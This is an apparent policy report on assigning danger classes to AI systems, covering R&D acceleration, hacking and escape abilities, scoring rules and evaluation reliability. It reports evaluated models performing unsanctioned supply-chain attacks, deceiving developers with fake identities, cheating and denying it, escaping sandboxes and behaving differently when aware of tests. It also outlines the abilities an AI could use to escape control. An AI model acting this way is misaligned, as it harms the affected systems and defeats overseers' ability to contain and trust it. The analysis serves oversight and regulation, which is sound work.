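Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges companies have no standard method for these measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. A model might overrate work by a similar model. If the same rater judged both months, this bias would affect the 26% figure more than the trend.

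Outsiders have had some chance to check Anthropic's claims. For METR's November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and could not settle the question even with this unusual access.

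The public can check even less. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic wanted to withhold details that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but it described much of the hidden evidence as open to several interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where experts might disagree.

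### More work by AI, but how much faster?

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests very different rates of acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Yet according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company judged in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

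Both can be true, because writing code is only one part of research. As Claude produced more code, human review became the constraint at Anthropic. The company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time.

A small example shows how large the effect can be. Ten engineers have 400 working hours a week between them. Without AI, each change to the software takes 6 hours to write and 2 hours for a colleague to review, so the team completes 50 changes a week. Now let AI write a share *a* of the changes, at no cost in staff time, while people still review everything. The number of changes completed each week is

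*N* = 400 / [8 × (1 − *a*) + *q* × *a*]

where *q* is the time in hours that a person needs to review a change written by AI. It could be longer than 2 hours because the reviewer can't ask a colleague what the code was meant to do, or because the AI makes unfamiliar mistakes.

| Share of changes written by AI | 2 hours to review each | 4 hours to review each | 8 hours to review each |
|---|---|---|---|
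| 0% | 50 a week | 50 a week | 50 a week |
| 80% | 125 a week | 83 a week | 50 a week |
| 100% | 200 a week | 100 a week | 50 a week |

In the last column, an index of AI's share of the writing would rise from 0% to 100%, but the team gets no faster. If each review takes 4 hours, the team at most doubles its output, however many drafts the AI can produce.

The same reasoning applies to the companies' thresholds. If the steps that only people can do took a fifth of a research project's time, the project can become at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. To reach OpenAI's fivefold threshold, a company would have to limit those steps to a fifth of the project's original time or less. For a twofold acceleration, they could take up to half.

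A company can get around this limit by having AI do the reviewing too. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Automated monitors checked their work, and only about 50 cases a week reached a person. No team could review a billion decisions by hand, so some automated review is unavoidable. But when a company removes human review to speed up its research, people are less likely to notice mistakes or sabotage. Assessors should record how much of the work AI does and how much of it people still check.

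### Turning the measurements into a class

Training compute is a property of the model itself, but the capacity for self-improvement depends heavily on the resources the model can use. One copy of a model on a student's laptop can suggest research ideas but can't train a successor. Thousands of copies with access to a company's code, data and chips might do much of the work of training one. Biosafety assessors already put the same organism at different levels depending on the volume in use. A self-improvement class would similarly have to cover the model together with the computing power, tools and permissions its developer gives it, and the developer would need a new assessment whenever any of these grew substantially.

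Assessors also lack a good baseline. OpenAI's High threshold compares its researchers with their own productivity in 2024, but the company's projects, staff and chips have changed since then. Anthropic's twofold standard requires an estimate of how fast its research would go without AI, and few people there still work without it. A company could randomly assign some projects to teams without AI and compare the results, but that would slow down part of its research.

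Regulators could instead watch the pace of AI progress from outside. Anterola and colleagues proposed this for automated research, treating a model that breaks the trend as the warning sign. This approach avoids relying on the companies' own ratings, but a break in the trend can have many causes. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, made an unusually large advance. Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the advance. He cites an internal survey of 18 Anthropic researchers in which only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher.

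The cause of an acceleration in AI abilities may matter less for assigning a danger class than Todd's question suggests. If abilities grow faster than people can test them, existing safeguards may become inadequate whether AI research agents or more chips caused the acceleration. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because limiting research agents would do little about an acceleration caused by more chips.

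A bigger weakness of watching from outside is delay. A company can use a model for research for months before releasing it, and until then only people inside the company can see a break in the trend. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They could detect an acceleration before the resulting products are released, but a regulator could use their findings to classify a system only if the company let them share the evidence.

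## Why should hacking and escape abilities raise a system's class?

Computing power, knowledge and the capacity for self-improvement help assessors judge how much harm a system could do. Skill at hacking also affects whether the safeguards work. Each danger class requires certain barriers, such as a firewall or a sandbox (a closed-off part of a computer where a program runs without access to the rest), on the assumption that they will hold. Most of these barriers are software, so a system that can break computer security may be able to get through them. Such a system needs stronger barriers even if it took little computation to train and knows little about anything else.

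An AI system that can hack may be able to break out of its sandbox, so assessors have to judge the system and the sandbox together. A sandbox that safely holds one model may not hold its successor. Biosafety staff, by contrast, can judge a microbe and its cabinet separately, because a deadlier virus is no better at getting through a sealed cabinet.

### Putting numbers on the argument

A simple model shows how much the barrier matters:

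expected harm = *p* × *H*

Here *p* is the chance that a system gets past its barriers in a year, and *H* is the harm it would then do outside, in arbitrary units. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| System and barriers | *p* | *H* | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large general assistant, poor at hacking, in a sandbox | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Small hacking agent in the same sandbox | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
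| Hacking agent with a second, unrelated barrier | 0.04 | 100 | 4 |
| Hacking agent with a second, similar sandbox | 0.16 | 100 | 16 |

The general assistant could do ten times as much harm as the hacking agent, but it is very unlikely to escape. In the same sandbox, the hacking agent's expected harm is 20 times the assistant's, so the hacking agent belongs in the higher class.

A second barrier helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. An agent that gets past each of two unrelated barriers 20% of the time gets past both 4% of the time. If the second barrier is another sandbox running the same software, both probably share the same flaws. The last row assumes that an agent that has escaped the first sandbox escapes the second 80% of the time. A higher class should therefore add a different kind of barrier, not another of the same kind.

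The table leaves out two effects that make hacking more dangerous. An agent that can break out of a sandbox can probably break into other people's computers too, so the same skill raises both *p* and *H*. Developers also run a model many times. If each run independently has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of 100 runs escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In practice, the runs may not be independent, because operators might notice a failed attempt and repair the flaw, or one copy might find a flaw and tell the others.

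### The abilities that count

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six abilities that could help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on these abilities, hacking and social manipulation both help an AI escape human control, and hacking also lets it steal hardware and money. Bostrom counts an ability only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A danger class needs a much lower threshold, because a system only has to defeat a company's sandbox to escape it.

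Four abilities bear directly on containment:

- Finding and using software flaws gets a system through barriers made of software. In OpenAI's own tests, its model GPT-6 Astra escaped a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath.
- Acquiring resources keeps a system running after it gets out. A developer can normally end an incident by switching off its own machines, but this fails if the system has rented or stolen others.
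- Copying itself makes an escape hard to reverse, because deleting one copy leaves the rest. Size is some protection. At one byte for each of its 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3 would take about six days to send over a connection of 10 megabits a second, which gives operators time to notice.
- Manipulating people gets a system past barriers that have no software flaw. An employee may hold the password, approve the update or carry a memory stick across an air gap.

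Assessors should test these abilities separately, since each defeats a different safeguard. They should also account for how one ability can make up for another. For example, a system that is poor at hacking might persuade someone to let it out, and a system that hacks well can steal the money it needs.

### What the tests have found

One of the hacking tests from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is The Last Ones, a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

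In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in development, finished 6 of 10 attempts at the first network. The difference from the earlier checkpoint could be luck, but the newer one also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. A rating based on training compute or generality would probably have put both checkpoints in the same class.

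Small gains in reliability at each step greatly increase a model's chance of completing a long attack. Suppose every step of The Last Ones were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt. A model would then need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to finish 3 attempts in 10, and a 98.4% chance to finish 6. A barrier that usually stops one version of a model may therefore fail to stop a slightly more reliable one.

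Like METR, AISI estimates time horizons, but for cyber tasks and at 80% reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives doubling times for this horizon of 8 months, estimated in November 2025, and 4.7 months, estimated in February 2026. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

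The newest results are uncertain because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. But a separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At either rate, a class based on last year's hacking tests would be badly out of date.

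Success rates in AISI's self-replication tests also rose steeply, from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but these tests took place in controlled settings. A copy in the outside world would have to keep running for longer and under worse conditions, with cloud companies closing suspicious accounts and owners reclaiming stolen machines. So the tests are better evidence that models have many of the necessary skills than that an escaped model could keep itself running.

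In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder network called Zero Energy. Its designers had strengthened its security and left no deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 and its median time was 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so an attacker could afford many attempts.

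A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. This makes the result weaker evidence about attackers who start outside a network. It may be more relevant to containment, because an AI trying to escape its developer's servers starts inside the network. However, a well-designed sandbox would give it far fewer things to attack.

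### Laboratory networks without defenders

The Last Ones had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to attacks. AISI also turned off one set of Windows security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

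Other tests have found clearer limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges. Astra still did not solve most of the medium and hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top category.

These are good reasons to lower the estimate of *p*, but it would have to fall a long way to change the class. In the invented example, defenders who stopped nine out of ten escapes would cut *p* from 0.2 to 0.02. The hacking agent's expected harm would then be 2, still twice the general assistant's.

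The tests may also understate what models can do. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached AISI's 100-million-token limit. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". Human defenders may also be scarce inside AI companies, since Anthropic already leaves most of the monitoring of its agents to software.

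Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated the abilities of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites their point that GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, Mythos Preview was less exceptional than Anthropic suggested, but the case for a rule that covers every developer is stronger, because two companies had models with these abilities.

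### Defenders need the same skills

AI systems that can find software flaws are useful to the people who have to repair them. During Irregular's tests, Astra discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which its makers can fix once they know about them. If a high class kept such models away from defenders, attackers might find the flaws first. Defenders may not have long to act. Haigh expects open models to reach cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

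A skill can raise a system's class even if it isn't bad in itself. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each danger as a hazard that can lead to an event and then to a consequence. He treats a model's capabilities as the hazard because people can use them for good or harm. Similarly, petrol is useful, but filling stations must still follow rules for storing it.

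A software company could have a model in a high danger class search an isolated copy of its code, then ask an engineer to check the proposed repairs. This works for routine maintenance but is less suitable for a hospital under attack, which may need an agent on its live network within minutes. A scheme that raises a system's class for hacking ability therefore needs a way to approve defenders in advance, or it will slow them down during an attack.

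### Ability and inclination

A locksmith can open other people's doors but normally doesn't. The chance of escape likewise depends on two things:

*p* = *t* × *s*

where *t* is the chance that the system tries to get out and *s* is the chance that it succeeds if it tries. A skilled hacker that almost never tries could have a lower *p* than a clumsy system that tries constantly. If developers could measure *t* reliably, they could reasonably put a capable but well-behaved system in a lower class.

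AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) suggests how difficult that is. AISI gave models a security test and checked whether they attacked anything outside it. Other language models simulated the entire environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

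Unclear instructions may explain part of this. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. But it occasionally completed an attack even after AISI had specified that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. The 29.2% is better evidence of willingness than of ability, because a simulated attack does not have to work against real software. It is uncertain evidence even of willingness, since Astra may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation.

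OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. This seems to conflict with the hacking result, but they could both be correct, because a hacking exercise invites attacks and office work doesn't. In that case *t* varies with the task, and a low value in one setting may not carry over to another.

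Other evidence makes it hard to assume that *t* is close to zero. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. In 2026, AI systems attacked real targets outside their tests. People can also supply the inclination by stealing a model or hiding instructions in something it reads.

Tests can also establish ability more firmly than good behaviour. Breaking into a well-built test network shows that a model can do so, but a model may behave well only because it has recognised the test. For now, the class should depend mainly on ability, and evidence of good behaviour should be used to relax particular duties.

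### Rating the model or the protected version

AISI disabled the Astra models' safeguards before testing them on Zero Energy, but the public uses versions with safeguards on. A regulator could give the protected version a lower class, which would reward developers for improving their filters. The time that AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the testers could still bypass the protections of every system they examined, and a serious attacker can spend several hours looking for a jailbreak.

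OpenAI rates Astra's cyber abilities as Critical and says that safeguards for such a model must cover both misuse and the model's own unauthorised actions, during development as well as before deployment. A class that applied only to the public version would not cover the period when the developer is still learning what the model can do.

A system's class determines how strong its safeguards must be, so assigning the class on the assumption that they are strong would be circular. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block the kind of attack that Astra made in the simulations. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks sandboxes and monitoring may also be needed, but warns that these could become less reliable as models get better at escaping.

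A regulator could instead class the model by what it can do without safeguards, then set different duties for each version. This would apply Kosoy's distinction between potential and effective class to hacking. The unprotected copy inside the company would need the strictest isolation, while the public version could stay online as long as its filters kept passing outside tests. An open model would not get this allowance, because anyone can remove its filters. Each new checkpoint would need its own hacking tests, since one version of Mythos Preview could finish Cooling Tower and an earlier one with the same name could not.

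## How are several measures combined into one class, and how reliable is the result?

Tests of hacking, autonomy and other abilities each produce a score, so a scheme needs a rule for combining the scores into one danger class. The rule can take the highest score, count how many scores are high, or add them up with weights. The same system can be placed in the top class under one rule and near the bottom under another.

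### Three scoring rules

Toh and Jain, whose tiers run from 1 to 3, use the highest of four results:

*T* = max(*c*, *a*, *d*, *s*)

where *c* is the tier for capability, *a* for autonomy, *d* for the consequences of failure in the system's field, and *s* for its purpose and demonstrated safety. A system with results of 1, 1, 3 and 1 goes into Tier 3.

The RT tiers count strong properties:

*RT* = *A* + *G* + *I*

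Here *A*, *G* and *I* stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and each is 1 if the system is strong in that property and 0 if it isn't. A system above the computing cap goes into RT4 however many of the three it is strong in. The Future of Life Institute uses a count because it expects the danger to come from the combination. A system strong in all three could do most of what a person can do, but faster and in many copies at once.

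A weighted sum gives some measures more influence than others:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*

Each *x* is a score on one measure, and each *w* is that measure's weight. The weights add up to 1. Cut-off values then divide the weighted total, *S*, into classes. Universities grade many courses this way, for example with 40% for coursework and 60% for the exam.

### The rules applied to four systems

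Four invented systems show where the rules disagree. A biology design model only proposes protein sequences. A broad chatbot answers questions at an expert level on most subjects but has no tools. A small coding agent is skilled at hacking and works unattended. Another agent, also unattended, trains its own successors and knows little outside AI research.

All the scores are invented too. They run from 1 (low) to 3 (high) for the measures that Toh and Jain use, while generality and expert-level intelligence are either present or absent, as in the RT tiers. A system with an autonomy score of 3 counts as strongly autonomous.

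| System | Dangerous capability | Autonomy | Consequences in its field | General | Expert-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology design model | 3 | 1 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Broad chatbot | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking agent | 3 | 3 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Successor-training agent | 2 | 3 | 2 | No | Yes |

Suppose that no system exceeds the computing cap and that purpose and safety don't change any tier. Two weighted sums combine the three numerical scores. One puts 60% of the weight on autonomy and the other puts 60% on consequences, with 20% on each of the remaining two measures. A sum of at least 1.5 puts a system in class 2, and a sum of at least 2.5 puts it in class 3.

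| System | Highest class | Strong properties | Weighted towards autonomy | Weighted towards consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology design model | 3 | RT1 | 1.8 (class 2) | 2.6 (class 3) |
| Broad chatbot | 2 | RT2 | 1.4 (class 1) | 1.8 (class 2) |
| Hacking agent | 3 | RT2 | 2.8 (class 3) | 2.4 (class 2) |
| Successor-training agent | 3 | RT2 | 2.6 (class 3) | 2.2 (class 2) |

Counting strong properties puts a chatbot with no tools in the same tier as an agent that trains its own successors, and puts the biology model below both. The rule treats every pair of properties as equivalent, although autonomy with expertise is a very different danger from generality with expertise. The advantage of counting is that the successor-training agent would move up to RT3 if it also became general, whereas the highest-class rule already puts it in the top class.

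The biology model and the successor-training agent swap ranks when the weights in a weighted sum change. Both sets of weights are defensible, and the scores can't show which is right, so a company with a say in the weights could lower the class of its own product. A weighted sum also lets a low score offset a high one. The biology model's lack of autonomy lowers its sum but doesn't make its designs less dangerous.

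The highest-class rule avoids these mistakes, but it can put too many systems in the top class. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) applies a version of the rule to AI agents that companies build for their own use. Assessors score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how much of its work people can undo, how long it remembers things and how many people it could affect. A single 3 makes the agent high-risk. The description of a 3 for the number of people affected includes "public-facing", so a museum chatbot that only gives opening hours could be rated high-risk.

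Liu and colleagues also average the twelve scores, with equal weights, to help separate low-risk agents from medium-risk ones. An agent is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. But the average can't reach 1.5 unless at least one score is 2 or more, so it never changes the result, and the framework is in effect a highest-class rule.

Adding measures makes overrating more likely. Suppose an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a harmless system the top score on any one measure, and the mistakes are independent. With *n* measures, the chance of wrongly putting the system in the top class is

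1 − 0.95ⁿ

The highest-class rule puts a system in the highest class that any one measure gives it, so a single wrong score can place it too high. If each measure has an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving the top score, the chance of at least one such error is 19% with four measures and 46% with twelve. A scheme that uses this rule should therefore have few measures and define the top score on each one narrowly.

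Overrating is still easier to correct than underrating, because a developer whose product is in too high a class has good reason to appeal. The highest-class rule is the best of the three for deciding which systems need attention. It's less useful for choosing safeguards, since the biology model and the successor-training agent are both in class 3 but need different safeguards. Regulators could solve this by publishing the individual scores along with the class and basing duties on which scores are high.

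### From scores to acceptable risk

All three rules have a deeper problem because the scores they use are only ranks, like places in a race. A 3 is more dangerous than a 2, but the scores don't show by how much, and a 3 for autonomy may not mean as much danger as a 3 for consequences.

One solution is to define the classes by expected harm. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how this could work. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which reports the results, recommends sorting systems by the likelihood and severity of the harm they could cause, as nuclear and aviation regulators do. In the paper's example, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both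 be unacceptable.

Precise probabilities are rarely available for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating likelihood and severity in wide bands, such as factors of ten. For example, assessors might judge that the annual chance of an accident is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and that it would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people. The expected harm is then between 1 and 100 deaths a year. That range is wide, but unlike a weighted sum of 2.6, it is measured in deaths, so a regulator can compare it with the range for a different danger.

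Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity the most promising field for numerical estimates because it has long experience of managing risk and an established system for reporting incidents. Small AI-assisted attacks will also probably come before large ones, which would give assessors data in time to correct their forecasts. For dangers that are hard to quantify, including damage to fundamental rights, the experts at the Oxford meeting propose describing harmful scenarios in advance. The top tier would apply when a scenario has fully occurred, and lower tiers would apply when its early signs appear. The experts would base tiers on capabilities alone only where neither numerical estimates nor scenarios work.

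Once the tiers measure harm, a regulator can either set a limit on risk and let the developer choose how to stay below it, or require particular safeguards whatever they cost. A risk limit rewards developers for finding cheaper safeguards, but it requires an estimate of how much each one reduces the risk. Such estimates are rare, so fixed requirements are more realistic for now, at least for basics such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

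The acceptable risk from each system also depends on how many systems there are. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of disaster from each system and approves 50 of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. A limit that looks strict for one company may therefore be too loose for the whole industry, and no single company can see the combined risk.

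Caputo and colleagues also want tiers to take account of benefits eventually, since keeping a useful system off the market deprives people of what it could do for them. They would wait until the measurements improve, because nobody can yet say how likely a particular model is to help cure a disease, or how to weigh faster economic growth against the deaths a terrorist attack might cause.

### Do different people reach the same class?

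A rule gives consistent results only if people agree on the scores. At CSET, Aiken (2021), in *Classifying AI Systems*, tested this in a survey experiment with 361 members of the American public, who made 1,831 classifications. Each respondent read short descriptions of three to five systems and sorted them with one of four frameworks:

- Framework A rated autonomy as high, medium, low or none.
- Framework B rated it as significant, some or minimal.
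- Framework C used descriptive labels: "perception" if the system only flags information for a person, "decision" if it makes a recommendation, and "action" if it acts without a person.
- Framework D had nine dimensions, including the system's industry, its data and the tasks it performs.

The first three frameworks also rated impact as high, medium or low. Framework D rated both autonomy and impact among its nine dimensions.

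Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose it, and accurate if at least 65% matched a classification agreed by experts. With Framework C, 44% of ratings were both. With Framework D, 51% were consistent and 48% were accurate. Both rates were more than double that of the weakest version, Framework A without a rubric (a short table summarising what each level means).

Respondents found autonomy much harder to judge than impact. Even with Framework C, their ratings were consistent and accurate for five of eight systems on impact but for only two on autonomy. Individual respondents using this framework matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings and 48% of autonomy ratings. If the two kinds of error were independent, a respondent would get both right only about 35% of the time. This is a problem for schemes in which autonomy can decide the class, such as Toh and Jain's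 and the RT tiers.

The evidence for rubrics is stronger than the evidence for any particular framework. Aiken randomly gave the rubric to about half of the people using Framework A, and those without it did significantly worse. She tested the other frameworks three months later with a partly different set of systems, so some of the difference between frameworks may come from the systems. A rubric is also easy to add, and the classification from Stanford Law School could benefit from one because it leaves open whether a system needs all five features of level D.

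Agreement among respondents doesn't guarantee accuracy. 76% of respondents using Framework D rated the autonomy of a program that predicts dangerous drug interactions as medium, but the experts had rated it low. Another program only scored the quality of face photographs, yet 64% of respondents thought it posed a risk to fundamental human rights. Aiken suspects that public debate about facial recognition influenced them. Official assessors might be just as prone to rate a system by its reputation.

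The experiment provides little evidence about frontier AI. The AI systems in it were mostly specialised tools, such as a missile defence system, an iceberg detector and a program that plays Go. Ratings varied more when a description gave no specific use, so a general-purpose assistant with thousands of uses would probably be harder to rate. On the other hand, the respondents had only a paragraph to go on and took about 11 minutes for the whole survey, while professional assessors would have test results and far more time. Eleven US government staff also took part and were slightly more accurate than the public, at 58% compared with 52%, but the group was too small to support a conclusion.

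### Errors in the measurements

Assessors can agree with each other and still rely on wrong measurements. One source of error is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

The effect of test awareness on a model's class depends on how the model behaves once it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it believes the situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, assessors will measure a rate of 8%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises nine tenths, they will measure 1%. To correct for this, assessors have to know how often the model recognises tests, but it may recognise one without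 mentioning it.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that a single figure for a model's awareness of being tested isn't enough. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* covers eight experiments on 37 open models and argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness was measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* examines the reasoning models write when they suspect a test, and distinguishes several interpretations of the situation, which affect behaviour differently. A model that thinks its abilities are being tested might comply with a dangerous request to show what it can do, while one that thinks its safety is being tested might refuse. Awareness could therefore make a system look more or less dangerous than it is.

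Testing is also incomplete. If a model behaves well in 100 independent test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time. For a model that handles a million tasks a day, 3% is 30,000 failures a day. More runs reduce this uncertainty, but they don't reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for.

Wisakanto and colleagues criticise current assessments for testing only a selection of well-known dangers and not writing down their assumptions. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues propose that assessors work systematically through a system's abilities, knowledge and means of acting, trace how each could lead to harm, and record the reasons for every estimate. The estimates would still rest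 on judgement, but other experts could see where they disagree.

A correct class can also become wrong later. If the invented chatbot's developer gave it a web browser, a command line and permission to work unattended, its autonomy score would rise from 1 to 3, and its class under the highest-class rule would rise from 2 to 3.

Caputo and colleagues would therefore forecast a system's rating before training, then rate it at checkpoints during training, after the main training run, and again after the later training that shapes its behaviour. After release, they would rate it again if a new technique for improving models or a skilled criminal group appeared. Retesting every old model would be expensive, so they suggest grouping models trained with similar amounts of data and computation, then testing one from each group. This would work only if similar models respond similarly to new techniques,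 which has not yet been shown.

They would also add a safety buffer to each measurement. If *m* is the measured risk, *b* the buffer and *L* the limit of a tier, a system moves to the next tier when

*m* + *b* ≥ *L*

A buffer is added to a system's measurement to allow for error. If the limit were 10, for example, a system measured at 7 would stay in the lower class with a buffer of 2 but move up with a buffer of 4. The buffer would be larger where measurements are less reliable, and also in the higher classes, where a mistake does more harm. Developers could then earn a lower class by producing better evidence. However, a buffer can only cover errors that assessors know about, so it offers little protection from a model that hides an ability.

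### Model, system or developer

A class makes more sense for a whole system than for a bare model, because tools and permissions can change the danger so much. Raters must still decide where one system ends and another begins. Liu and colleagues give a group of cooperating agents the tier of its highest-tier agent. This works when one dangerous agent directs several harmless ones, but it would put a thousand medium-risk agents working together in the same tier as one of them alone.

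*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argues that the law should focus on the developer. It compares AI companies with banks, which regulators supervise because a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's own procedures fail. Regulators can instead approve a medicine as a product, because what its maker does after it leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous.

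A regulator that rated each model separately would miss dangers that don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a company's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A company could also have a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it, and the two could be more dangerous together than either is alone.

A sample law in the paper covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The developer would report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the models it is training, storing or selling. Regulators would then have less need to decide whether an update counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, from simple disclosure to supervision like that of a nuclear plant.

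They also see a perverse incentive in rules that apply once a model shows a dangerous property, because a developer can avoid the rules by not looking for that property. A spending threshold removes this incentive, because it covers the company whatever its tests find. The incentive could return if the law also imposed heavier duties on the company's more dangerous systems, so a law that combined the two approaches would need to require tests for dangerous properties.

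Companies might try to avoid the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. A spending threshold will also miss dangerous abilities if they spread to small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier.

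Of the invented systems, a law based on spending would probably cover the makers of the broad chatbot and the successor-training agent, because both are likely to be expensive. It could miss the makers of the biology model and the hacking agent, because a university could build the first and a small company the second, each for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave narrow systems to other laws, so their proposal could cover company-wide duties, such as security and staff vetting, but could not replace danger classes for individual systems.

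### Who should assign the class

Toh and Jain compare three ways to rate AI systems. Developers can rate their own systems, which is fast but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carry authority but are coarse and slow to change. Independent bodies can certify a class from published tests and the developer's evidence. Toh and Jain prefer independent certification and would add an international standards organisation, modelled on the one that publishes the internet's technical rules, so that a class means the same in different countries.

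Independent raters need access to non-public information to classify a system well, because a certifier limited to published tests would mostly be checking the developer's documents. Aiken found that classifying a system's technical features takes more information than is usually public. METR could not determine whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold even with confidential data.

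The experts at the Oxford meeting agreed that the current mix of company, government and outside assessment is probably not the best, but they did not settle on a replacement. Caputo and colleagues note that developers have the most technical expertise, but that competition gives them a reason to cut corners, especially on their most advanced and therefore riskiest systems. Auditors and regulators can also come under the influence of the companies they oversee.

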